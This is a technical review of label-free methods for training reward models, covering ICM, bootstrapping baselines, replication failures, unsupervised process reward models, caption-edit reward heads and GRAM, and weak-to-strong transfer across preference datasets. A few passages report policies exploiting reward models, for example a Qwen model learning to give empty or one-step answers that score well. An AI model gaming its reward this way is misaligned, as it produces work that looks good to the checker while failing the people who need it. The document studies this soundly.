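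Sonnet's label-free reward model may have had a higher variance because ICM selects labels that follow a consistent pattern, while human labelers disagree with each other. Suppose people prefer one kind of answer in 75% of similar pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits those labels best by scoring that kind of answer 1.1 points higher. If ICM's labels favor it 95% of the time, the best difference is 2.9 points. This explanation is speculative, and researchers often rescale scores before training the assistant, which would cancel the effect if all score differences grew by the same factor. But it would account for faster learning without any gain in accuracy.

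One commenter on Wen and colleagues' online announcement suggested that an assistant could more easily exploit overconfident label-free reward models. Another replied that multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change which answer scores highest, and that exploitation usually comes from scoring bad answers above good ones. If that is right, the near-chance accuracy on the hard sets is a bigger concern than overconfidence, and the effects of that low accuracy might appear only with more training.

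### A reward model as the judge

Both versions of the paper used one of Anthropic's own reward models as the judge, a common practice because human evaluation is expensive. Using a reward model as the judge was harmless in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, because the judge had also labeled the training pairs and so defined what counted as a good answer. But an assistant for the public is supposed to satisfy people, and the Opus reward model only approximates what people want.

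Its errors may also favor one of the assistants. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on an open model from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family. They had each reward model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those based on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom". The researchers had earlier found the same contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

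The underlying language models had the same leanings before any reward training. When Christian and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, Llama leaned toward "freedom" and Gemma toward "love" every time, and the contrast usually grew with model size. They also trained their own reward models on identical data and found the difference surprisingly durable.

They did not test Claude models, but Sonnet and Opus may well share preferences in a similar way. Training on human labels can shift a reward model away from the preferences it acquired in pretraining. ICM's labels come from the pretrained model, so they would tend to reinforce those preferences, and a judge from the same family might then favor the label-free assistant.

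*Preference Leakage* (2025) found a comparable bias in AI judges. In most of the model pairs it tested, the judge clearly favored the student model trained on the judge's own output. But those students had imitated written answers, while the label-free assistant learned only from scores, so the bias could be weaker here.

The bias could also run the other way. The Opus reward model presumably learned from Anthropic's human labels, so it may share some of the labelers' habits with the assistant trained on human labels. Nobody has measured either effect in this experiment, and it is hard to guess which is larger.

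The pattern of results makes the question more pressing. The label-free assistant lost on math and code, where a calculation or a test program could confirm the judge's verdict. It won on chat and safety, where the verdict depends most on the judge's taste. Asking people to compare a few hundred of the chat and safety answers without knowing which assistant wrote them would be a much better test. (With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points, so a 60% win rate would be clear.)

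### What people still supplied

The label-free reward model still depended on some human decisions. People chose the conversations and the training tasks, and they wrote the claim that the model had to judge, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM gives people only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. The three adjectives in the claim don't specify, for example, how much medical detail is helpful or when a refusal becomes excessive, so the answers to such questions come from the base model.

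The comparison also used fewer human labels than "production-grade" might suggest, since that term describes their quality. The reward models trained on only 5,000 pairs, while one public dataset that Christian and colleagues used has about 77,000. ICM could use more pairs too, but its average with Sonnet rose by only 5 points when the number of pairs increased tenfold. The experiment doesn't show which method would win with the amount of data a company would normally use.

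Human preferences could also have reached the base model through pretraining. Wen and colleagues state that the production data was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining corpus, which rules out memorized labels. But the web now includes many conversations with chatbots trained on human feedback, along with discussions of what makes a chatbot helpful or harmless. A base model trained on this text may recognize a good assistant's answer partly because human feedback shaped the chatbot answers in it.

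## How much of the label-free result do simpler methods reproduce?

Simpler methods reproduce most of the label-free result, at least with small training sets. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested methods built from individual components of ICM, using the same datasets and similar settings. A combination of two components closed 83% to 100% of the gap between an unaided base model and the same model prompted with gold labels, in a fraction of ICM's search time. But when they trained on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, gold labels did much better. They also failed to reproduce ICM's results with its published code.

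This was not a hostile replication. One of the researchers, Fabien Roger, is also an author of the ICM paper.

### The simple methods

Shrivastava and colleagues list five things that might make ICM work: seeing examples of the task at all, reusing the model's own predictions as examples, starting with its most confident predictions, removing contradictions, and maximizing mutual predictability. They built methods from the first four, leaving out mutual predictability, which is the central quantity in ICM's score.

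The simplest method prompts the model with a few training items, half labeled True and half False at random, followed by the item to label. The labels carry no information, but the examples show the model the task and the answer format.

Another method has the model label every item zero-shot, meaning without examples, and then applies a rule to remove contradictions. On Alpaca, the rule compares the claims "A is better" and "B is better" for each pair of responses and gives True to the one the model rates more likely, as scalable ICM does. Suppose the model gives "A is better" a 90% probability and "B is better" 80%. Labeled separately, both claims would get True, so one label would be right and one wrong regardless of which response the model rated higher. Comparing them cancels the model's general tendency to answer True and keeps its slight preference for A. On GSM8K, the rule takes the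 solution to each problem that the model rates highest. If the model gives it more than a 50% chance of being right, that solution gets True, along with any others that have the same final answer. All other solutions get False.

Bootstrapping feeds the model's predictions back to it:

1. Label a random subset of the training items zero-shot.
2. Draw a new subset, and label each item using a prompt that contains eight of the earlier predictions, half of them True and half False.
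3. Use the new predictions as examples in a longer prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues used 128 examples to label test items directly, and 32 to produce labels for finetuning.

More rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points. A variant reused only the most confident predictions, 64 True and 64 False out of every 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping. Confidence filtering helped more in Shi and colleagues' math experiments, which measured confidence by agreement among ten written solutions rather than by a single probability.

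For finetuning, the researchers labeled 512 items, trained the model on them, used the updated model to label the next 512, and continued for three passes through the data.

### Results by dataset

The table compares the simple methods with gold labels used in the same way, either as examples in a prompt or for finetuning. The GSM8K results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the rest from a 70-billion-parameter one.

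| Dataset | Prompt with random labels | Prompt with bootstrapped labels | Finetuning on consistent zero-shot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One example comes within 1 point of gold labels | Little left to gain | Nearly matches gold labels |
| GSM8K | Four examples add about 10 points, then accuracy stalls at about 61% | Needs at least two rounds for much of a gain | Nearly matches gold labels |
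| TruthfulQA | Four examples add about 13 points | Each round comes closer to gold labels | Falls short of gold labels |
| Author gender | Worse than no examples | One round matches gold labels | Not reported |

With two random labels in the prompt, the model recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between its zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy when prompted with many gold labels. Finetuning on labels produced this way recovered 62% to 96% of the corresponding gap. The best simple method, bootstrapping with contradictions removed after each round, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with finetuning.

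These shares resemble PGR, but their baseline is the unaided base model, whose accuracy is very low, instead of a weak supervisor. On GSM8K, four random labels raised accuracy from roughly 51% to 61%, while gold labels raised it to about 68%. The random labels therefore recovered nearly 60% of the gap, although they contained no information about which solutions are correct.

The Alpaca result matters most for reward modeling. One example with a random label cannot teach a model what people prefer, so the base model must already have been able to compare responses, and its 50% score must have come mostly from failing to recognize the task. ICM's 18-point gain over the unaided model is therefore weak evidence of how much its search helps.

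Random labels seem to help only in small numbers. On GSM8K their benefit peaked at four examples, while gold labels kept improving accuracy up to 16. A plausible explanation is that the model learns the format from a few random labels, but a long list of them suggests that the labels follow no rule. This would also explain why random errors did so much damage in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, who filled the prompt with examples.

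### Coherence without the search

None of this means that coherent labels are unimportant. Bootstrapping labels each item in light of other labels, so it probably raises mutual predictability without calculating it. Qiu and colleagues analyze a version that labels items one at a time, each conditioned on all the earlier ones. They prove that it approximates drawing whole sets of labels with probability proportional to

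2^(βχ),

where χ is a set's coherence (the base-2 log of its joint probability), as long as β is close to 1. Larger values of β concentrate the draws on the most coherent sets, and there the approximation can fail. Under this theory, bootstrapping is a good substitute for a search when typical coherent labels are accurate enough, and a poor one when only the most coherent set will do.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) gives direct evidence that coherence matters. The researchers used ICM to label the opinions and preferences of particular groups, such as Republicans or people in Turkey, then put the labels into a chat model's prompt. On a dataset of preference pairs for four types of user, the model was 78.7% accurate with ICM's labels and 79.2% accurate with gold labels. On two sets of opinion survey questions, ICM's labels did better than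 gold labels by less than a point. When the researchers scrambled ICM's labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points on the surveys and by less on the preference pairs.

However, Mahbub and colleagues did not compare ICM with bootstrapping. Their experiment supports using coherent labels, but bootstrapped labels may be just as coherent.

Other comparisons suggest that the search is unnecessary. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a probe trained on mutual predictability was about as accurate as the older CCS method on several datasets. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' announcement, another person replicating ICM reported that consistency and the words that name the task, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", mattered much more.

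### Larger training sets favor gold labels

The full Alpaca and GSM8K training sets have more than ten times as many labeled items as Wen and colleagues used, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on them. Finetuning on gold labels raised accuracy by about ten points. The simple methods raised it less, in most cases not at all, and with some of them accuracy fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data.

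The collapse occurred when the model kept relabeling the data during training, which presumably let its errors compound. Labeling everything once before training prevented the collapse but did not close the gap. Fixed labels from bootstrapping or from random-label prompts gave no better results on the large sets than on the small ones. On the small sets, fixed zero-shot labels did significantly worse than labels updated during training.

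Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a small training run mostly elicits what the model can already do, while a larger one teaches it new knowledge, for which the model's own labels are a poor source.

An earlier study by Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, shows a similar pattern. They tested a form of bootstrapping on 13 language tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also finetuned the model to maximize the joint probability of its own answers. The table gives average accuracy.

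| Use of labels | No labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1% | – |
| Examples in the prompt | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Finetuning | 83.1% | 90.1% |

With prompting, label-free answers did about as well as gold labels on 10 of the 13 tasks. The average difference grew from 3.3 points with prompting to 7.0 with finetuning, where the gold-label model could learn from the full training sets. On TREC, which involves sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, finetuning reached 61.9% without labels and 93.7% with them.

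Claims that label-free training matches human labels should therefore state how many human labels were used in the comparison. On Alpaca, ICM scored 68.0% and the model trained on individual people's labels scored 65.5%. If training on the full set raised the human-label score by ten points, ICM would trail by 7.5 points instead of leading by 2.5. Its PGR, measured from the unaided model's 50%, would fall from 116% to about 71%, even though its own accuracy had not changed.

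This calculation assumes that ICM would gain nothing from more data, which nobody has established. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM with the full training sets and say only that it might fall behind too. The Claude experiments also suggest that it might. With Sonnet, ICM's labels were about as useful as human labels at 512 pairs but less useful at 5,000. The comparison matters less for tasks that people judge badly, since nobody could collect 30,000 reliable labels for those.

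The missing test would be difficult to run because the compute for ICM's search grows with the square of the number of items. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200s, which are high-end AI chips. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples labeled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes. If ICM took four hours per batch of 256, it would need nearly 20 days to label 30,000 items, compared with 20 hours for bootstrapping. Alizadeh and colleagues also say they used only 2,024 of about 1.7 million moral judgments because of the compute ICM requires. The scalable version of ICM avoids the quadratic growth, but it requires many finetuning runs.

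### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with settings the original authors confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256. When the task was guessing an author's gender, accuracy reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

Stopping at the peak would not be a fair fix, because finding it requires gold labels. An accuracy of 46% is no better than guessing. Each Alpaca pair contributes two opposite labels, so 256 labels amount to only 128 independent judgments, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the search had settled on preferring the worse response, accuracy would have been far below 50%, so the labels more likely drifted toward a pattern unrelated to quality. Comparing ICM's score for these labels with its score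 for the gold labels would show whether the search failed or the wrong labels scored higher.

The original paper's checks included a run without the label column and an independent reimplementation. They are evidence against a bug, which would be the simplest explanation for the results. Outsiders cannot rerun the reimplementation because its base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is not public.

Others have made ICM work on open models. Mahbub and colleagues used the original settings. Feng also co-wrote the ICM paper, but Alizadeh and colleagues are an outside group. Their labels for everyday moral judgments were at least 81% accurate with each of four models.

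Instability in the search could explain these mixed results. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring labels, which may have filtered out failed runs. Even so, one 7-billion-parameter model did worse with ICM's examples than zero-shot on three of their four datasets. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered α, the weight on mutual predictability, from 50 to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They adjusted it without gold labels, but another user might judge differently when to lower it and by how much.

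The prompts in the published code ended with a space, a small flaw that complicates comparisons with the original scores. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the following word, so a prompt that already ends with one makes them more likely to continue with a number. For example, after "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end, it may continue with a distance in kilometers. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by more. Shrivastava and colleagues had to compare their results with ICM's published scores, which probably came from the flawed prompts, so this comparison favors the simple methods. Their comparison with gold labels does not have this problem.

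### Leaked labels and memorized data

ICM's TruthfulQA score has a separate problem because the consistency rule grouped answers by their gold labels, which leaked label information. The ICM paper describes a different rule, which only forbids two different answers from both being true. Shrivastava and colleagues give an example of how the leak works.

For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so under the rule they must be all true or all false. A model that has learned that London is the seat of the British government can therefore reject Saint Petersburg without having learned anything about it. The four answers also contradict each other, which could lower the mutual predictability of labeling them all true.

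The leak probably accounts for only part of the result, since accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so their consistency-based scores on this dataset may also be too high.

The models might also have seen the test data during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data, but they give reasons to doubt that this explains their results. The base models scored close to chance without examples, and the true-or-false versions of GSM8K and TruthfulQA that the researchers created differ from the published ones. They also cite work suggesting that leaked benchmarks are a serious problem for Qwen models but not for Llama.

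Low zero-shot scores are weaker evidence against memorization than they seem. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example removed most of the deficit, so a model can score low without examples and still know a great deal, including memorized answers. Changing the format only partly addresses this problem, because a model that remembers the answer to a math problem can still use it to judge a proposed solution. But memorization would probably also help a model trained on gold labels, so it does not explain why ICM did about as well as one.

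Shrivastava and colleagues note that all their tests favored label-free methods, because the data was roughly balanced between true and false, every item had a definite answer, and no misleading feature stood out more than the correct one. Some of the same researchers later removed these advantages in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

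## What other reward models have been trained without human preference labels?

ICM and bootstrapping rely on a language model's judgments of complete answers. Researchers have also trained reward models on a model's judgments of single steps in a solution, on the true continuations of web pages, and on captions that a program altered to introduce errors. Some of these reward models work about as well as ones trained on human labels, but mainly on math and image descriptions, where it is fairly clear what counts as an error. In most cases the researchers also used some labeled data, often to choose a setting or a checkpoint.

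### ICM on moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. They trained a first reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, and trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model matched human labels on 71.3% to 75.4% of held-out judgments, which they describe as close to the result with human labels. ICM's own labels were at least 81% accurate on a smaller sample, so the extra steps probably lost some accuracy.

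They then trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model trained on human labels. The label-free assistant won 71.7% of the comparisons between them, but the paper does not identify the judge. If the judge was the label-free reward model, the result would mean little, because the label-free assistant was trained to score highly on it.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. This fits the idea that label-free methods work best for concepts that are salient to the model, since ordinary text contains many judgments of everyday behavior.

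Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 social groups. ICM got 4.1% of statements wrong, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for their chat versions. The test suits ICM unusually well because the expected answer for each right is the same for every group, and ICM selects labels that the model can predict from one another. The other models judged each statement separately.

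### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Training one normally requires people to mark the first wrong step, or at least known final answers from which to work out where a solution went wrong. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a written solution and propose a position j for its first error. Mark every earlier step "+" and step j "−". If the proposal is that there is no error, mark every step "+".
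2. Show the marked solution to a language model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) and read off the probability it gives to each mark. The score is log p⁻(step j) + Σ log p⁺(step t), where the sum runs over the steps before j.
3. Put about 13 marked solutions into one prompt, so that the model scores each in light of the ones before it, and average the scores.
4. Add a small output layer for step scores to a copy of the model, and train the copy by reinforcement learning to propose positions with a high average score.

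Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives them 90%, 30% and 60% chances of being correct. A first error at step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.7, or −0.46. The alternatives score lower, at −2.30 for step 1, −2.23 for step 3 and −1.82 for no error.

Like ICM's mutual predictability, the joint score can be very high when every label is the same. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than roughly three quarters of the labels are either "first step wrong" or "no error". The trained reward model judges each solution separately, so the long prompts are needed only during training.

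The first test was to find the earliest error in math solutions from ProcessBench, which experts had labeled. The baseline was the same language model judging each solution alone. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

| Problems | F1, baseline | F1, trained | First errors located, baseline → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 37% → 44% |
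| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 33% → 41% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 22% → 35% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 19% → 34% |

These are large gains without labels, but the trained model still misses about two thirds of the first errors on the hardest problems. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse than the best supervised models at this task, but argue that it does well in practical use.

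One such use is picking the best of eight solutions. On average over three math tests, the label-free model picked a correct solution 60.1% of the time, while nine supervised models did so 60.0% to 60.8% of the time. A perfect picker would have reached 69.1%. All ten reward models scored within a point of each other, so this comparison is hardly able to separate good ones from mediocre ones. When larger models wrote the solutions, taking the most common answer was also hard to beat. The clearest advantage over this majority vote, 6.9 points, came with a 1-billion-parameter model, 256 attempts per problem, and a search guided by the step scores.

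The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter math model with three kinds of reward. Its average accuracy on the three tests was 47.3% with the label-free reward model, 43.2% with a reward for correct final answers, and 45.8% with a reward model trained on step labels, measured at the last checkpoint before the math model learned to exploit that reward. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter math model, training collapsed within 50 iterations with the reward model trained on step labels but lasted the full run with the label-free one.

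Training did not stay stable with every model. When the researchers trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the supervised reward model failed after about 30 iterations because Qwen learned to give empty answers, which scored well. The label-free reward model failed after about 100 iterations, when Qwen began writing one sensible step and stopping. This probably happened because the training algorithm used roughly the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution, so each added step risked lowering the reward. It is still unclear why the label-free reward model was harder to exploit.

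### Continuations of web pages

Another approach constructs pairs whose better member is known in advance. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split each passage of math text from the web into a beginning and a continuation. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train reward models to score each beginning's true continuation above the continuations of the other passages in the batch. A batch of 32 passages provides 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without any labels.

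A 3-billion-parameter Llama base model trained on 11 million tokens of text improved its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, to about 36%, where guessing gives about 25%. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points on the math portion and 5.4 on safety. These are the largest gains seen during training, and finding them requires the benchmark's labels, as in OpenAI's early-stopping results.

When the researchers cut the text only between sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to the wrong continuations, which then came mostly from unrelated pages and were easy to reject. When they cut mid-sentence, many of the wrong continuations came from the same page, so the reward model had to learn finer distinctions.

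Fan and colleagues also used a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to train assistants on math. As a control, they used the same reward model before any training on web text, with a randomly initialized output layer. The table gives the assistants' accuracy. The Skywork column gives the range for two reward models from an existing family trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Assistant and test | Before training | Untrained reward model | Web-text reward model | Skywork |
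|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 26.8% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 41.9–43.9% |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.9–83.3% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 42.3% | 42.8% | 43.7% | 44.7–46.5% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 88.2–88.4% |

In the first row, the assistant gained 15.2 points with the reward model trained on web text and 13.1 with the untrained one. Training on web text added 0.7 to 2.1 points across the four comparisons. Being "competitive with supervised reward models" is a modest achievement, because a reward model with a random output layer comes within a few points of them.

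### Altered captions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, applied the same idea to models that process both images and text. Each pair consists of a real caption and a copy damaged by a program, which might change "three green bottles on a shelf" to "four green bottles on a shelf". The program can also swap colors, sizes and positions, shuffle sentences, replace the end of a caption with the end of another, or substitute a different image's caption. Building 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core.

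The researchers train only a linear head and leave the underlying model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged. They average the model's activations over the response at one intermediate layer to get a vector h. The head then computes the score r = w · h, where w is a list of learned weights. For the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, w has just 2,048 numbers.

The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a set of human-labeled preference pairs about images, compared with 65.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its results look less favorable when the score is broken down.

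| Reward model | Overall | Hallucinations | Reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, trained head | 72.4% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 47.5% |
| 8B, trained head | 68.2% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 42.5% |
| 2B, trained head | 66.9% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| 2B, no training | 56.9% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 52.5% |

Hallucinations, meaning claims about things that are not in the image, make up 60% of this benchmark and closely resemble the edits used in training. On general questions, the category closest to ordinary preferences, the trained heads did no better than guessing. On another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 32-billion-parameter head averaged 59.9%, about the same as GPT-4o. The underlying model scored 64.6% there when the researchers asked it which answer was better, though that takes more computation per comparison.

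### Same benchmark score, different reward

The choice of edits determines what the head learns. For a simplified version of the training, Li and colleagues show that the best weights satisfy

w = (β/λ) · E[σ(−β w · d) · d],

where d is the activation average for a real caption minus that for its damaged copy, β is a fixed scale, λ sets the penalty on large weights, and E is the average over training pairs. The σ term is small for pairs the head already ranks correctly with a wide margin, and larger for those it gets wrong. The weights are therefore an average of the differences between real and damaged captions, with more emphasis on difficult pairs. Different kinds of damage give a different average.

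They tested this by sorting the edits by how much each one changed the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the 15,000 edits that changed the score most and another on the 15,000 that changed it least. The two heads scored about the same on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, a difference of 6.4 points, while on reasoning the first head did better, at 63.4% to 56.8%. The standard error of the hallucination difference is about 2 points with 749 pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A similar experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model gave a smaller gap of 4.4 points.

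A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have considered these two heads interchangeable.

The same problem is more extreme with length. Although both heads trained on the same kinds of edit, the 2-billion-parameter head tended to give shorter answers higher scores (a correlation of −0.57 between length and score), while the 8-billion-parameter head gave longer ones higher scores (0.44). On a safety category where length happens to predict the correct answer, the smaller head scored 99.8% and the larger 18.7%, so the researchers leave that category out when comparing heads.

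High benchmark accuracy also failed to predict practical value. None of the heads trained on edits could pick captions with fewer hallucinations than the model's default output. A head trained instead on the model's own captions, sorted by an automatic check for objects that are not in the image, reduced the share of captions with hallucinated objects by 5.1 points. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%. (The same automatic check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, so captions may not have become more accurate in other respects.)

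### GRAM: unlabeled pairs first, then labels

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses human preference labels but is designed to need fewer of them. It trains a Llama chat model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write two different answers to each prompt, without labels showing which is better. In the second, it learns from labeled pairs to read a prompt with two answers and reply "A" or "B" to identify the better one. The first stage should teach it how answers to the same prompt can differ.

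The second stage uses label smoothing, which gives the wrong letter a small share ε of the target probability. If z is the model's raw score for the preferred answer's letter minus its score for the other, the loss becomes

−log σ(z) + εz.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the lead z widens. The second term penalizes wide leads, so with the paper's ε of 0.1, the total loss is lowest when z is about 2.2 instead of infinity.

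All the 8-billion-parameter models in the table trained on the same labeled data, about 400,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Test data like the training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, outputs a score | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Generative, outputs a letter | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Generative with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% |

Label smoothing alone added less than a point on RewardBench, so most of GRAM's advantage over the ordinary generative model seems to come from its training on unlabeled data.

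Wang and colleagues also report that GRAM reached 75.6% on a summarization task with 3,000 labeled summaries, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. But GRAM had already been trained on 400,000 general preference labels. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the unlabeled data. A model trained only on 5,000 labeled summaries reached 56.5%. Training first on 100,000 unlabeled pairs raised accuracy to 67.4% when none of the pairs involved summaries, and to 74.7% when all of them did. Unlabeled pairs can evidently replace many labels, especially when they come from the same domain as the task.

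### Where human input still enters

Unlabeled data can still reflect human judgments. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that this happens in computer vision because people decide which pictures to take and keep, and which differences between pictures a training method should ignore. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly argues that rewards based on a model's certainty or on agreement among its answers may still depend on references and rules that people wrote.

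The altered captions, for example, are edited copies of captions that people wrote, and the researchers decided that colors, numbers and positions were the details worth getting right. When they paired the human captions with model-written captions instead of edited copies, the resulting head was only 36% accurate on Multimodal RewardBench. Those pairs also differ in length and style, and the head presumably learned those differences.

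Lao proposes a checklist for disclosing such inputs, which includes whether researchers tuned anything on the evaluation data. Li and colleagues disclose that they tuned one choice this way, using the human labels in Multimodal RewardBench to decide which layer the head should read. The table compares the chosen layer with the last layer, where a developer without labels would probably have put the head.

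| Underlying model | Multimodal RewardBench (used to choose the layer) | VL-RewardBench (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 69.6% → 72.4% | 65.9% → 68.0% |
| GLM-4.1V, 9B | 62.8% → 69.2% | 59.8% → 60.2% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.8 points on the five categories that the researchers use to compare heads. On the benchmark not used to choose heads, it gained 2.1 points and the other model gained 0.4. Without any labels, the smaller model would therefore have roughly tied with GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench instead of beating it by two points.

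Choosing one of 36 layers takes only about five bits of information from the labels, far too few to describe what people like. But that information was hard to get any other way. Two of the models have 36 layers each, and the best layer was six below the top in one and twelve below in the other, so a developer could not copy the depth from a similar model. The usual training settings hardly mattered, since choosing the best of 540 combinations changed the benchmark score by 0.03 points. How much accuracy the tuning added is therefore more informative than whether a method used labels for tuning.

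The process reward model does well by that standard. Gadetsky and colleagues chose how to combine step scores by comparing two options on their test problems, but the options differed by at most one point on average. They also wrote a prompt instructing the model to treat every step after an error as wrong, and they used solutions that somebody had already divided into steps.

The starting model is a larger and less visible input. The process reward model, the caption heads and GRAM all started from models already trained to follow instructions. Developers often use human preferences in that training, so part of what looks like label-free judgment may come from earlier labels. Fan and colleagues tested both instruction-trained and base models. Their best result on the original RewardBench was 73.8%, from an instruction-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, while a Llama base model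 with 3 billion reached 65.6%. These models also differ in size and family, so the comparison can't show how much the earlier training contributed. Repeating the experiment with the base and instruction-trained versions of the same model would show that.

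## Do these methods hold up on new preference data and against misleading features?

Researchers usually test reward models on data that resembles the training data, but a reward model in use has to score answers to whatever people ask. In experiments with six public preference datasets, strong students trained on weak labels and models trained on gold labels both lost accuracy on new data, but the students usually remained more accurate than their weak supervisors. Misleading features are a more serious problem for label-free methods, most of which lose a lot of accuracy when the data contains a feature more salient than the truth, such as a professor's endorsement of an answer.

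### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Le and colleagues trained weak-to-strong reward models on one dataset and tested them on others about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

| Dataset | Quality | Training pairs | Test pairs | Preferred answer is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | 115,396 | 2,332 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 17,708 | 915 | 56% |
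| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 53,748 | 1,728 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | 42,254 | 2,298 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 26,874 | 1,222 | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 7,862 | 973 | 34% |

The datasets also differ in who judged the answers and how. People picked the better of two answers for Anthropic Helpful, and several annotators graded each pair for HelpSteer3. GPT-4 rated the answers for UltraFeedback, so that dataset's "gold" labels come from a model. HelpSteer3's prompts are also more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful.

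Le and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as weak supervisors, each to train an 8-billion-parameter student from the same family. They split the training pairs between supervisor and student as OpenAI did. Every accuracy is an average over three training runs.

Besides PGR, Le and colleagues report the student's raw gain over its supervisor on familiar data and on each new dataset. They also calculate a net transfer score, the gain on new data minus any loss on familiar data. For example, one Llama student gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, the source of its training data, so its net score was −5.72.

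### Familiar data: high percentages, small gains

The table shows how well plain training on weak labels works on test data from the same source. Each cell shows the supervisor's accuracy, then the student's, with the ceiling in parentheses.

| Training data | Llama | PGR | Qwen | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% → 75.7% (79.3%) | 32% | 75.7% → 72.7% (79.2%) | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% → 72.6% (72.6%) | 99% | 71.1% → 71.5% (71.3%) | 173% |
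| UltraFeedback | 74.9% → 76.7% (77.3%) | 73% | 77.0% → 76.6% (77.4%) | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.0% → 73.1% (72.5%) | 123% | 71.8% → 73.3% (72.7%) | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9% → 90.8% (89.3%) | 146% | 88.0% → 88.8% (88.1%) | 1,025% |
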